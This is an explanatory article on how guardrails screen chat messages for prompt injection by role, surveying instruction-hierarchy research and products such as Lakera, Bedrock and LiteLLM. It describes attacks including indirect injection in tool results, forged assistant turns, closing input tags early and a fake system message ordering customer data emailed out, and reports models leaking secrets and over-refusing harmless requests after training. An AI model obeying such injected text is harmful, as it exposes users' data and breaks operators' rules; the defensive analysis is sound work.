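# Screening chat histories for injected instructions by message role

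## Messages, roles and injected instructions

Screening a chat history for injected instructions means checking the messages an application sends to a large language model for instructions whose author has no authority to give them. Companies that run assistants for customer support, office work or programming have reason to do this because the model reads text from the company, the customer, and whoever wrote the web pages, emails and database entries that the assistant looks up. The screening software, called a guardrail, sits outside the model, checks its inputs or outputs, and may act on what it finds. Each message has a role, a label for where the message comes from, and a guardrail can use that label to determine how suspiciously to treat the text.

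### The message list

For example, a shop's website might have a support assistant. A customer has ordered a kettle, and partway through her conversation with it, the application holds the following message list.

| No. | Role | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Rules for the assistant: help with orders and returns only, offer no discounts | The shop's developers |
| 2 | user | A question about when the kettle will arrive | The customer |
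| 3 | assistant | A short reply promising to look up the order | The model |
| 4 | assistant (tool call) | A request to run the order lookup with her order number | The model |
| 5 | tool (result) | The order record: dispatch date, courier, and a product note | The shop's database; an outside seller wrote the note |
| 6 | user | A second question, about returning the kettle if the colour is wrong | The customer |

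A tool here is a function that the application runs when the model requests it. Message 5 has a single role but contains text from two authors, one of whom, the seller, is not part of the conversation.

Role names differ slightly between companies. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, lists five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In gpt-oss, the system message holds settings such as the date and the reasoning effort, and the shop's rules would go in the developer message. In an earlier document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) explained that the application, not the model, sets the role, and that the user role is a catch-all for data as well as the place for what end users type. So a message labelled "user" may well contain a pasted document that no user wrote.

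### From message list to token sequence

The kettle conversation takes two calls to the model. In the first, the application sends messages 1 and 2, and the model returns 3 and 4. The application then runs the lookup, adds the result and the customer's new question to the list, and sends all six messages, because many chat APIs (the interfaces applications use to reach a model) keep nothing between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, that interface is stateless by default, and developers send the full conversation history with each request. The earlier assistant messages in that history need not come from Anthropic's model, Claude. A developer can write them, and an attacker can forge them if the application is carelessly built.

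Some services can now store the conversation. Anthropic has a beta feature that does this for short periods. OpenAI also describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, but it lets developers chain a new request to an earlier response. The model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the previous input tokens in such a chain as input again. An instruction hidden in the seller's note therefore reaches the model on every later call, as long as message 5 stays in the history.

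The model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it reads and writes. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, explains that a template converts the list of roles and contents into a single string, often with special markers where a message begins or ends. Two chat models built on the same base model can use different markers. One template in the guide puts markers around the user's messages only, while another names each speaker. If the application leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

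The shop's rules and the seller's note are both tokens in this sequence, with no barrier between them. The model learned in training to treat text differently depending on the marker before it, but that learning can be shallow. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a text's style affects the role a model perceives more than the tags around it do.

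### Prompt injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow instructions that the text's author has no authority to give. If the customer writes that the shop's rules have expired and the assistant may now give discounts, that is a prompt injection, since only the shop can change the rules. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) points out that the target is the application more than the model, so the possible damage depends on what the application can access. An assistant that can only chat will at worst promise a discount the shop didn't authorize, while one that can read and forward email can leak an inbox.

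An indirect injection is a prompt injection carried by third-party content. Suppose the seller's product note contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to recommend the deluxe kettle. The customer typed nothing unusual and doesn't know the instruction is there. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and argued that the distinction between data and instructions becomes unclear once an application feeds retrieved text to a model.

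A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A mild example is asking the assistant to play a rude pirate and, in character, write something cruel about a neighbour. This is a jailbreak even if the message list has no system message, because it tries to get around the model's training rather than any instructions in the conversation.

Products often use a single detector for injections and jailbreaks, which is reasonable because the two overlap. The pirate request also breaks the shop's rules, so one message can be both. Their wording also overlaps, with claims of new authority, announcements that earlier rules no longer hold, and invented characters. There is some evidence that they share more than wording. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to resist injections, deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, and still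 measured an improvement of over 30% in resistance to jailbreaks. But the overlap is much weaker in tool results. The seller's line about the deluxe kettle is polite and contains nothing that models are trained to refuse, so a detector that looks for forbidden content would miss it.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers' main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy. They train the model to rank instructions by their source and to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The idea comes from Wallace and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above third-party content.

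The hard part is that a model should still follow most instructions from lower levels of the hierarchy. A customer's request for an answer in Spanish fits the shop's rules, so the assistant should follow it. For such aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the injected text. When they applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, robustness rose on all the main evaluations, by up to 63%, but the model became more prone to refuse harmless requests on two test sets of borderline cases. They still expected powerful attacks to succeed, and described system-level guardrails as complementary to their training.

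Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a June 2026 paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, put the ranking into formal terms. Their order is

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

where history means the earlier conversation. Let $\mathcal{I}(C)$ be all the instructions present in a message list $C$, and let $\ell_i$ be the rank of the message that instruction $i$ comes from. The instructions the model should follow are then

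$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \{\, i \in \mathcal{I}(C) : \text{no } j \in \mathcal{I}(C) \text{ with } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}$$

"Conflict" here covers any action that the higher-ranked parties explicitly prohibited or did not authorise. The seller's line therefore conflicts with the customer's request, even though nobody prohibited talk of deluxe kettles.

$\mathcal{I}(C)$ is difficult to evaluate because whether a message contains an instruction depends on the rest of the list. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data to report. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to them, the same email carries an implied instruction to answer, and possibly to reveal something confidential. A guardrail therefore can't always determine whether a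 tool result is an attack from its text alone. Wallace and colleagues had trained on the simpler assumption that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool is misaligned, and they listed this among the things to refine.

### How well models keep to the ranking

Kariyappa and Suh tested three models on conversations that opened with a system instruction and ended with a user message that contradicted it, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. They read the reasoning each model wrote before answering to find the step at which it went wrong. A model can miss one of the relevant instructions, notice both but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly but not follow that ranking in its reply.

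Models generally failed more often as the distance between the two instructions grew, most clearly on rules about format and wording. When nothing separated the instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came mostly from ranking them wrongly; in longer conversations, it increasingly overlooked one. On conflicts over secrets and access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step, writing the reply. In one test conversation, for example, the model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, but then rewrote the system instructions as pseudocode and included the secret code.

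The most telling result for screening comes from a small synthetic task in which the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and the last user message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh gave the same model the separate task of judging whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, its accuracy was near-perfect at every length. The test covered only one model and one artificial conflict, but it suggests that a model can detect a violation much more easily than it can avoid committing one while doing another task.

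Larger comparisons show that models enforce the ranking unevenly. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed system messages over conflicting user messages 84.6% of the time, but followed user messages over conflicting instructions in tool results only 69.6% of the time. The differences between models matter more than these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool results, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted only 5.4% of them. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tools, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Models also complied better with rules protecting information and actions than with rules about the form of the answer, averaging 80.3% on disclosure but 49.8% on language and format. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a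 company that sells AI security. Their scenarios come from templates, with no attacker reworking a failed attempt, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

Part of the trouble may be that models respond to a line's position as well as its role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they were delivered to 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the later one often won. A policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model. It won most of them in the two gpt-oss models, counting only cases where those models acted on either line. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and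 colleagues (2026) found a similar split among eight models: some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in some the system role made no difference. Both studies used mild conflicts over matters such as formatting, and Laddha and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so the rates may not carry over to the shop's assistant.

Laddha and colleagues also found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged. A shop that relies on the ranking alone would therefore usually not learn that the ranking had failed. A guardrail can keep its own record, and it can read the message list before the template turns it into tokens. At that stage the role is a field in a data structure, and no wording in the seller's note can change it from tool to system.

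An outside check also doesn't have to rely on the model to follow instructions. Kariyappa and Suh tested a monitor that ran the same model a second time over the conversation. If it found a conflict, it inserted a warning and restarted the reply. Against attacks that adapted to each refusal, the monitor cut successes on GPT-5.3 by 45%. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the conflict, but the model complied despite the warning. Software that refused the request whenever the monitor detected a conflict would have stopped those attacks, though it would also refuse customers when the monitor was wrong.

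### Measuring a detector

Error rates describe the detector, the part of a guardrail that classifies text or an action as an attack or not. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it marks as attacks. Precision is the share of its detections that are real attacks.

Kariyappa and Suh tested their monitor on 541 rule-following conflicts and 541 harmless conversations. With Gemma-4-31B-IT doing the checking, it caught 539 conflicts and raised 1 spurious alarm. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 531 and raised 66 spurious alarms. (They did not count alarms that a judge found defensible, so a strict false positive rate could be higher.) Recall is nearly the same for the two models, at 99.6% and 98.2%, but their precision would differ greatly when attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand sent to the shop is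 an attack, about a third of the alarms would be real at Gemma's rates, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Claude's.

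## Why system prompts and user messages are screened differently

The shop's system prompt goes to the model on every call. If the guardrail blocks whatever the detector marks as an attack, wrongly marking a customer's question gets that one customer a refusal, while wrongly marking the system prompt stops the assistant from working for everybody. Several products therefore treat the first message in the list, the system prompt, differently from the customer's messages. They also do this because the developer who writes the system prompt is entitled to instruct the model, and because a legitimate system prompt looks like an attack to a detector that receives only its text.

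### The developer's right to instruct

The first reason is that text written only by the shop's developers can't, by definition, contain a prompt injection. An injection's author lacks the authority that the instruction hierarchy (OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command) gives the developer. Any injection alarm a detector raises on the developers' text is therefore false, so scanning that text can lower precision but can't improve recall.

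The argument for exempting system prompts is weaker for jailbreaks. A developer could write a system prompt meant to get forbidden content out of a model, and the model's supplier or the developer's employer might well want to know. The exemption makes sense when the guardrail is meant to protect the developer.

### Why a system prompt looks like an attack

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a guardrail with Bedrock, its service for running language models. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* illustrates the second reason with an example. The developer's system prompt tells the model that it is a polite, kind and helpful banking assistant designed to help users with their banking information. A user then tells the model that it is a chemistry expert designed to assist users with information about chemicals, and asks how to make sulfuric acid.

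The two texts have the same structure. Each opens with "You are", names an occupation, and then uses "designed to" to introduce what users need. Neither mentions earlier instructions, so a search for phrases like "ignore everything earlier" would match neither. (In another AWS example, which does contain such a phrase, a banking customer tells the model to become a professional chef and explain how to bake a pizza.) The chemistry message ends with a request, as most honest questions do. It is an attack because a customer wrote it in an application whose purpose the bank had already set.

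A detector that receives only text must give the same words the same score, whoever wrote them. Let $d(x)$ be the score for text $x$. If a user copies the bank's system prompt into the chat box and changes only the occupation, $d$ will probably return similar scores for the original and the copy, and a threshold that blocks one will tend to block the other. Adding the role $r$ as an input, $d(x, r)$, lets the scores differ. The way to use the role that takes the least compute is to skip the detector when $r$ is system.

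According to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the documentation for a commercial guardrail, the most common attack pattern is to add text that looks like system instructions to a model's input. Attackers have good reason to write this way, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a text's style affects the role a model perceives more than its role tags do. A detector trained on such attacks partly learns what system prompts look like. Training it on more system prompts labelled as harmless would reduce the false alarms, but without the role as an input, the detector would also learn to pass attacks written in the same style.

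LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to many models and can run guardrails on those requests. Since version 1.103.0, its guardrails have scanned the main system prompt in requests that use Anthropic's format. Claude Desktop and Cowork, two Anthropic applications, send a long system prompt with every request. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* warns that a strict prompt-attack filter, such as Bedrock's, can block that prompt even when the user's text is harmless.

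The same false alarm can occur in a user message if the application adds instructions to what the user typed. Suppose the shop appends a reminder to every customer question to answer briefly and discuss only orders. The detector then receives a developer's instruction under the user role, and nothing marks where the customer's words end. Lakera advises developers to submit the user's original text for screening and keep their own instructions in separate system messages. If a gateway can't access the original text, Lakera suggests removing known instruction patterns or adding them to a list of allowed text.

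### How products encode the difference

Lakera uses only a message's role to decide whether it can be screened. *Screening Agent Conversations* lists system and developer messages as "not screened" and describes them as trusted context, with no detectors available. A prompt-attack detector can check the text of user, assistant and tool messages if the Lakera customer's policy turns it on. A developer who puts a shop's rules in a system message and a shopper's question in a user message doesn't need to configure anything else for the two to be treated differently. The rule has no setting for a system message that is only partly trusted.

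In Bedrock, how a developer marks text depends on how the application calls the model. AWS's examples for the InvokeModel operation put the system prompt, background information and the user's question in one block of text, so the guardrail can't use roles to tell them apart. Instead, the developer puts input tags around the user's part. In the banking example, the chemistry message goes inside the tags, where the prompt-attack filter evaluates it, and the bank's instructions go outside.

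AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that Bedrock's guardrail normally processes the whole prompt if it contains no tags, but the prompt-attack filter requires them. A developer who turns on the filter but forgets the tags gets no prompt-attack filtering from it. Ordinary testing may not reveal the mistake, because harmless messages go through as expected.

Each tag consists of a fixed prefix and a suffix of 1 to 20 letters and digits that the developer chooses. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a user who learned it could close the tag early and place the rest of the message outside the scanned region. The suffix has to stay secret because the tag is text in a prompt that the attacker helps to write. A role stored in a separate data field doesn't have this weakness.

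Converse, Bedrock's operation for chat applications, takes messages with roles. The developer can also mark text for screening by putting it in a guardContent field. The effect depends on whether these blocks appear in the system prompt, the messages, or both. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes four cases, summarized below for prompt attacks.

| | Messages contain a guardContent block | Messages contain no guardContent block |
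|---|---|---|
| **System prompt contains a guardContent block** | System prompt: only the marked text. Messages: only the marked text | System prompt: only the marked text. Messages: all ordinary text |
| **System prompt contains no guardContent block** | System prompt: nothing. Messages: only the marked text | System prompt: nothing. Messages: all ordinary text |

"Ordinary text" leaves out tool results, which the guardrail does not evaluate in this arrangement.

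If a developer marks nothing, Converse skips the system prompt and scans what the user wrote (the bottom right-hand case). This default is sensible for the shop, but InvokeModel doesn't apply the prompt-attack filter to an unmarked prompt. A team that moves working code from Converse to InvokeModel without adding tags would therefore lose that filter.

The left-hand column needs more care, because a single guardContent block anywhere in the messages exempts all message text outside such blocks from the scan. In one of AWS's examples, a user message contains an unmarked instruction to answer only with a list of songs, followed by a marked request for a heavy metal playlist. This is useful when a developer's instruction has to go in a user message and shouldn't be scanned. But if somebody later pastes a customer's document next to that instruction without marking it, the guardrail will skip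 the document too. A developer can check for this by turning on tracing, which makes the guardrail report how much of the text it covered. The sample report for the heavy metal request gives 39 of 72 characters, and the remaining 33 match the length of the developer's sentence.

Tags and blocks let whoever writes the application decide what gets screened, and a large company's security team may not want to rely on dozens of development teams to get it right. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (January 2026), a preview document, describes a setting that makes a company-wide guardrail ignore input tags, so that no team can avoid it by tagging only part of the input. The version AWS later released to all customers, described in its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, offers two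 options. "Comprehensive" applies the guardrail to everything regardless of tags, while "Selective" relies on the caller's tags.

According to AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding*, administrators choose between the selective and comprehensive modes separately for system prompts and for messages. A sample policy from AWS uses the selective mode for system prompts and the comprehensive mode for messages, so a development team can keep its own instructions out of the scan but can't exempt anything a user wrote. Using the comprehensive mode for both would presumably bring back the original problem of sending the bank's "You are" to the detector along with everyone else's, though a company that doesn't trust its own developers might accept that.

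LiteLLM has an option that excludes system messages from the scan but still sends them to the model. An administrator can set it for the whole gateway or for one guardrail, and the guardrail's setting overrides the gateway's. The option doesn't affect several guardrails that read the raw request directly, including Google's Model Armor, so these could still block system prompts when it is on.

For requests in Anthropic's format, the option covers only the main system prompt, which has its own field. LiteLLM still sends entries labelled "system" in the message list to the guardrail, because it treats them as client input. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends such entries mid-conversation. Some contain details of the user's computing environment, and others contain corrections that the user typed while a tool was running. A "system" entry can therefore contain text the user just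 wrote, and LiteLLM goes by the entry's position in the request rather than its label.

### The system prompt as context

A guardrail that doesn't screen the system prompt can still use it as a standard for judging the user's messages, since many requests are out of place only in a particular application. The security company Pangea builds its detector for malicious prompts partly around this idea. *AI Guard Malicious Prompt Detection Best Practices* (McCorkendale, 2025) describes three kinds of check. User-input analysis examines the user's message alone, user-system alignment compares the user's message with the system prompt, and assistant-system alignment compares the model's reply with the system prompt.

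As an example of comparing a user's message with the system prompt, McCorkendale describes a virtual assistant on a healthcare platform whose system prompt restricts it to general health topics and forbids questions about insurance. A user asks whether a particular insurer covers a colonoscopy in California. A detector would have no reason to flag this question on its own, but it clearly violates the system prompt, and McCorkendale thinks the detector should block it. If an application submits only the user's message, the detector can only check that message on its own, which is enough for blatant cases such as a request to reveal the system prompt.

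McCorkendale argues that detecting prompt injection requires context because an injection makes a model execute unintended instructions, and identifying those requires knowing which instructions were intended. That is persuasive for injections, but his example of a patient asking about insurance isn't one. The patient hasn't tried to change the assistant's rules and probably doesn't know what they are. The model could decline in one sentence and suggest calling the insurer, whereas a guardrail that blocks the request classifies an honest mistake as an attack. A company may have good reasons to keep its assistant off insurance questions, but it should probably count these detections separately, or its record of attacks will include many honest mistakes by patients. McCorkendale gives no error rates for any of the three checks.

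*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) treats scope as a separate problem and calls such requests off-topic, meaning irrelevant to the domain or scope set by the system prompt. A language model writes pairs of system and user prompts, some on-topic and some off-topic, and a classifier learns to distinguish them, so the method needs no records of real conversations. The paper tests two classifier designs. A bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the user prompt into separate numerical representations, while a cross-encoder reads them as one joined sequence. The bi-encoder should need less computation for a shop whose system prompt rarely changes, because the shop can process that prompt once and reuse the result. The cross-encoder can relate particular words in the user's question to particular words in the system prompt's rules.

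Neither approach distinguishes a user who repeats the shop's rules from one who contradicts them, and the two can sound alike. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, argue that existing detectors produce false alarms because they tend to treat any instruction as malicious. They classify an input $x$ by comparing it with $s$, the higher-priority instruction that sets the task. For a user message, $s$ is the system prompt. The three classes are aligned instructions, misaligned instructions, and inputs that neither reinforce nor contradict the task. Wallace and colleagues used the distinction between the first two in training. For example, a customer who writes "stick to my order, please" gives the assistant an aligned instruction, while one who tells it to forget about the order and discuss discounts gives it a misaligned one.

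The classifier uses attention, the weights with which a language model draws on some tokens when it processes others. For every token $i$ in the input and every token $j$ in the higher-priority instruction, Jia and colleagues collect the attention weights from all $L$ layers of the model and all $H$ attention heads in each layer. This gives a vector $\mathbf{z}_{i,j}$ with $L \cdot H$ numbers for each pair of tokens. On average, misaligned inputs attend more weakly to the higher-priority instruction than the other two classes do. The better of their two versions passes each vector through a small encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$, averages the results over all the pairs, and classifies the average:

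$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\left(W \cdot \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{z}_{i,j}) + b\right)$$

Here $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\hat{y}$ gives the probabilities of the three classes. Dividing by the number of pairs lets one classifier handle texts of any length. The other version averages the raw vectors first, which takes less compute but can dilute the signal from a short hostile phrase in a long message.

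Jia and colleagues also trained a classifier with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, and it was worse at catching misaligned inputs. They attribute this to the fact that aligned and misaligned instructions can share most of their wording and produce similar attention patterns, so the classifier learns more when the training data label them separately. The result supports giving a detector the system prompt as context, but GPT-4o generated the text in the main benchmark, which covers 80 invented agents in eight fields, and real users' messages are less tidy. The method also needs access to attention weights, so a guardrail in front of a closed commercial model would have to run its own open model.

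A detector can only use the system prompt if it receives it, and products differ here in a way that is easy to miss. With Lakera, the application sends the system message along with the rest, and the guardrail raises no alarms on it but can use it when it judges other messages. One of Lakera's detectors flags a tool call if the action is dangerous and nothing in the system or user messages warrants it. (It ignores calls that are merely off-topic, a narrower standard than Pangea's.)

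LiteLLM's skip option removes system messages from the guardrail's input. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, it does so even for Cygnal, Gray Swan's detector, which judges a model's answers and tool calls by the conversation before them. An administrator who turns on the option to stop false alarms may therefore also remove the instructions Cygnal could have used to recognise a real violation.

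### Untrusted text inside the system prompt

Both reasons for the exemption assume that the developer wrote the whole system prompt, but many developers write only part of it. Suppose the shop's developers personalize its assistant by adding the customer's name, her saved delivery instructions, and a few notes from earlier chats to the system message. The customer typed the delivery instructions herself on her account page. If she wrote there that she qualifies for a discount, the model receives that claim with the same authority as the shop's own rules.

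The usual defences all fail once an injected sentence is in the system prompt. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy gives the sentence the developer's authority. Lakera doesn't screen it, and neither does Converse unless the developer has marked it for screening. Comparing the customer's next message with the system prompt makes matters worse, because her request for a discount now matches what the system prompt appears to allow.

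Retrieved documents raise the same difficulty. AWS suggests that an application may leave search results outside the input tags if they come from trusted documentation. That is reasonable for the returns policy, which the shop wrote, but would be a mistake for the product note, which came from an outside seller, even though both might come from the same database.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) finds the same root cause in a more complicated setting, that of harnesses, the software around a model that runs its tools and assembles the text for each call. The paper argues that a harness can't avoid assigning levels of authority, and that models learn to rely on the labels even from ordinary training data, where system and user messages mostly hold text for the model to follow.

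All this assumes the label shows where the text came from. But harnesses repeatedly rebuild the context, for instance when one agent hands a task to another, and text can come out with a higher-ranked label than it had going in. He et al. point out that the original source is lost at that moment, before any defence has made a decision. The model then applies the ranking correctly but obeys the wrong party. A second model that reviews risky actions can make the same mistake, because the history it reads appears to contain the user's permission. Better training in the hierarchy wouldn't help, because the model already follows the labels.

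He et al. studied programming agents. In the shop's case, the relabelling is simpler because the developer's own template does it whenever it fills in the customer's details, but the same information is lost. A guardrail that receives the finished system message can't determine who wrote each sentence.

### Moving, marking or scanning the text

The most direct remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the system message. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers not to put untrusted variables in developer messages, where they give attackers the highest degree of control, and to pass them through user messages instead. The shop would move the saved delivery instructions to a user message, where they would rank below the shop's rules and the usual detectors would scan them. User rank suits text the customer typed, but it is too high for the seller's note, which is better left in a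 tool result.

Lakera similarly recommends that developers submit reference documents for screening as additional user messages. This applies to the copy of the conversation sent to the guardrail. The application can arrange the messages differently for the model, so a team can have the documents screened without rewriting its prompts.

Some data can be restricted to a form that can't contain instructions. OpenAI suggests extracting only specific fields from outside input, such as a choice from a fixed list. If the shop stores the delivery preference as "front door", "neighbour" or "collection point", the customer can't add a sentence about discounts there. Her name still needs a free text field, and OpenAI says that such measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

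If the text has to stay in the system message, the developer can mark it for screening. With Converse, the developer puts a guardContent block around the delivery instructions but not around the shop's rules. The guardrail then checks the marked part of the system prompt and all the ordinary text in the messages, as in the top right-hand case in the table. With InvokeModel, the developer adds another pair of input tags. Moving the text is safer where possible, because marked text still has the authority of the system message. If the detector misses an injection there, the model receives it as an instruction from the developer, whereas the model has some reason to resist a missed injection in a user message.

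Companies can also screen text when they store it. Lakera recommends this for knowledge base documents that rarely change, to save time and money on each request. Screening notes from earlier chats when they are saved has a further advantage, because the application can still determine at that point whether a note came from the customer, the model or a web page.

Developers can also choose to scan the system message. The example code on the page for Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, an open framework for guarding AI agents, assigns Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for prompt attacks, to both the user and system roles. The sample scans only user messages, however, so it shows that this setup is possible but not how many legitimate system prompts the detector would flag. The shop's developers wrote its original system prompt in full, so scanning it would add false alarms without helping to stop injections.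 Once the prompt includes the customer's delivery instructions, the scan could catch an injection in them.

A team that scans everything still has to deal with alarms about its own wording, and could handle them the way Lakera handles alarms about tool definitions. These definitions tell a language model what each tool does. They act as instructions, but outside suppliers may write them, so Lakera can screen them. Its detector sometimes flags a legitimate definition because it reads like an injection. A developer who has reviewed the definition can exempt it. The exemption applies only to that exact name and description, and ends if anyone edits the description.

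The shop could do the same with its system prompt by reviewing the text once, exempting that exact version and scanning anything that differs. This would work only for the fixed part. A prompt that included each customer's details would never match the reviewed version, so the developers would first have to separate their own sentences from the text they paste in.

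## How assistant turns and tool results are screened

The labels on messages 3 to 5 of the kettle conversation don't prove that the text is the shop's own, even though its model wrote two of the messages and its database returned the third. Whoever sends the message list can write an assistant message, and a tool label shows which function returned a text but not who wrote it.

### Invented assistant turns

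Suppose the shop's chat window keeps the message list in the customer's browser and sends the whole list to the shop's server with every new question. The browser fills in both the role and the text of each message, so the customer can edit either before the list is sent. If she changes message 3 from a promise to look up the order into a promise of a 20% discount, the model receives the altered message as its own earlier reply.

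Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem reported in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (March 2025) that most of the models they tested complied with fabricated chat history.

The simplest defence is to keep the history on the server. The browser sends only the new question, and the server adds it to its own copy of the conversation under the user role, so the customer cannot write an assistant message. Russinovich and Salem warn that storing every user's chats can be expensive, though this is probably a bigger problem for a large chatbot company than for a shop.

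One suggested alternative that takes fewer resources is to sign the history. The browser keeps the history, but the server uses a secret key to compute a signature over it, and the browser returns both with the next question. If the customer has changed a word, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the request. This works for models behind an API. Somebody who runs a downloaded model controls its input completely, so the model itself would have to reject histories without a valid signature.

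Signing each message separately would leave a gap, because the customer could still drop, reorder or reuse genuine messages. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, link the steps with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. After each step, the system computes

$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r)$$

Here $H_n$ is the fingerprint of the conversation so far, $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that authorised the step, $r$ is the result, and $\|$ joins the pieces end to end. If someone alters an early message, every later fingerprint changes. Each request also carries a sequence number, so the system can reject an old request that somebody sends again.

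Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the method extends. The paper reports that the method detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but it gives only one representative attack per category and few details of the evaluation. The properties of the hash function are a better reason to believe that the chain exposes tampering. But a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed a text since the server signed it. If the seller's note has already misled the model into writing a bad reply, the server will still sign it.

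Some guardrails, including Lakera's, can also scan assistant text for injections. The scan might catch an instruction that the model has repeated from a web page in a genuine reply. Server storage and signatures would both let that reply through. But scanning is a poor defence against forged turns. An invented promise of a discount reads like ordinary customer service. Lakera also raises alarms only on the latest exchange, on the assumption that earlier calls covered the rest, so it would miss an invented turn further back that was never in an earlier call.

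An attacker who can't edit the message list can still type an imitation conversation, complete with assistant replies, into a single user message. The role field is correct and any signature would be valid, so the guardrail has to detect the imitation from the text. Microsoft says Prompt Shields, its detector for prompt attacks, covers such mock conversations.

### Tool results and tool definitions

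The shop's own order lookup can return an injection, because it copies whatever the seller wrote in the product note. Microsoft (2025) points out that an injection needs no particular file format and can be plain text. Lakera treats every tool result as untrusted, including results from the developer's own tools. The application sends each result to the guardrail before the model reads it. In one of Lakera's examples, an account lookup returns a customer's name and social security number, followed by a fake system message with an instruction for the assistant to email out all customer data. The prompt-attack detector and the data-leakage detector both flag this tool result.

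Tool definitions also need screening because the model receives them whenever the tool is available, so an instruction hidden in a definition keeps working even if no tool returns anything hostile. Many definitions come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Lakera advises developers to screen definitions when they first connect to such a server and again whenever the definitions change. Its detector checks the complete definition, including parameter descriptions.

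The exemption for reviewed definitions depends only on the name and description, but it makes the detector skip the whole definition. A supplier could therefore add an instruction to a parameter without losing the exemption. A developer who exempts an outside tool should probably compare its full definition with the reviewed version on each connection.

Lakera has five detectors for text: Prompt Defense (which looks for prompt attacks), Content Moderation, Data Leakage Prevention, Malicious Links, and custom guardrails that the developer writes. The role or field determines which detectors can run.

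| Role or field | What it carries | Available detectors |
|---|---|---|
| system and developer messages | The developer's instructions | None |
| user messages | What the end user typed | All five text detectors |
| assistant messages, text | The model's reply | All five text detectors |
| assistant messages, tool calls | The function the model wants to run, with its arguments | Data Leakage Prevention on the arguments, Dangerous Deviation, Tool Allow/Deny List |
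| tool messages | What the tool returned | All five text detectors |
| tools field | The tool definitions | Prompt Defense |

A detector runs only if the developer's policy assigns it to that place. An empty result for the seller's note can therefore mean either that the note is harmless or that no detector checked it. An assistant message can contain both text and a tool call, and Lakera screens the two separately.

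In its tests of LlamaFirewall, Meta divided the work in a similar way. Prompt Guard scanned user and tool messages, where an injection might arrive. A separate check called AlignmentCheck read the assistant messages, which contained the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. (An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly.)

Bedrock's Converse covers much less. According to AWS, none of the guardrail's filters, including the one for sensitive information, evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments the model generates for a tool call. In the kettle conversation, the guardrail would miss an injection in the seller's note and a card number that the model put into the arguments of the order lookup.

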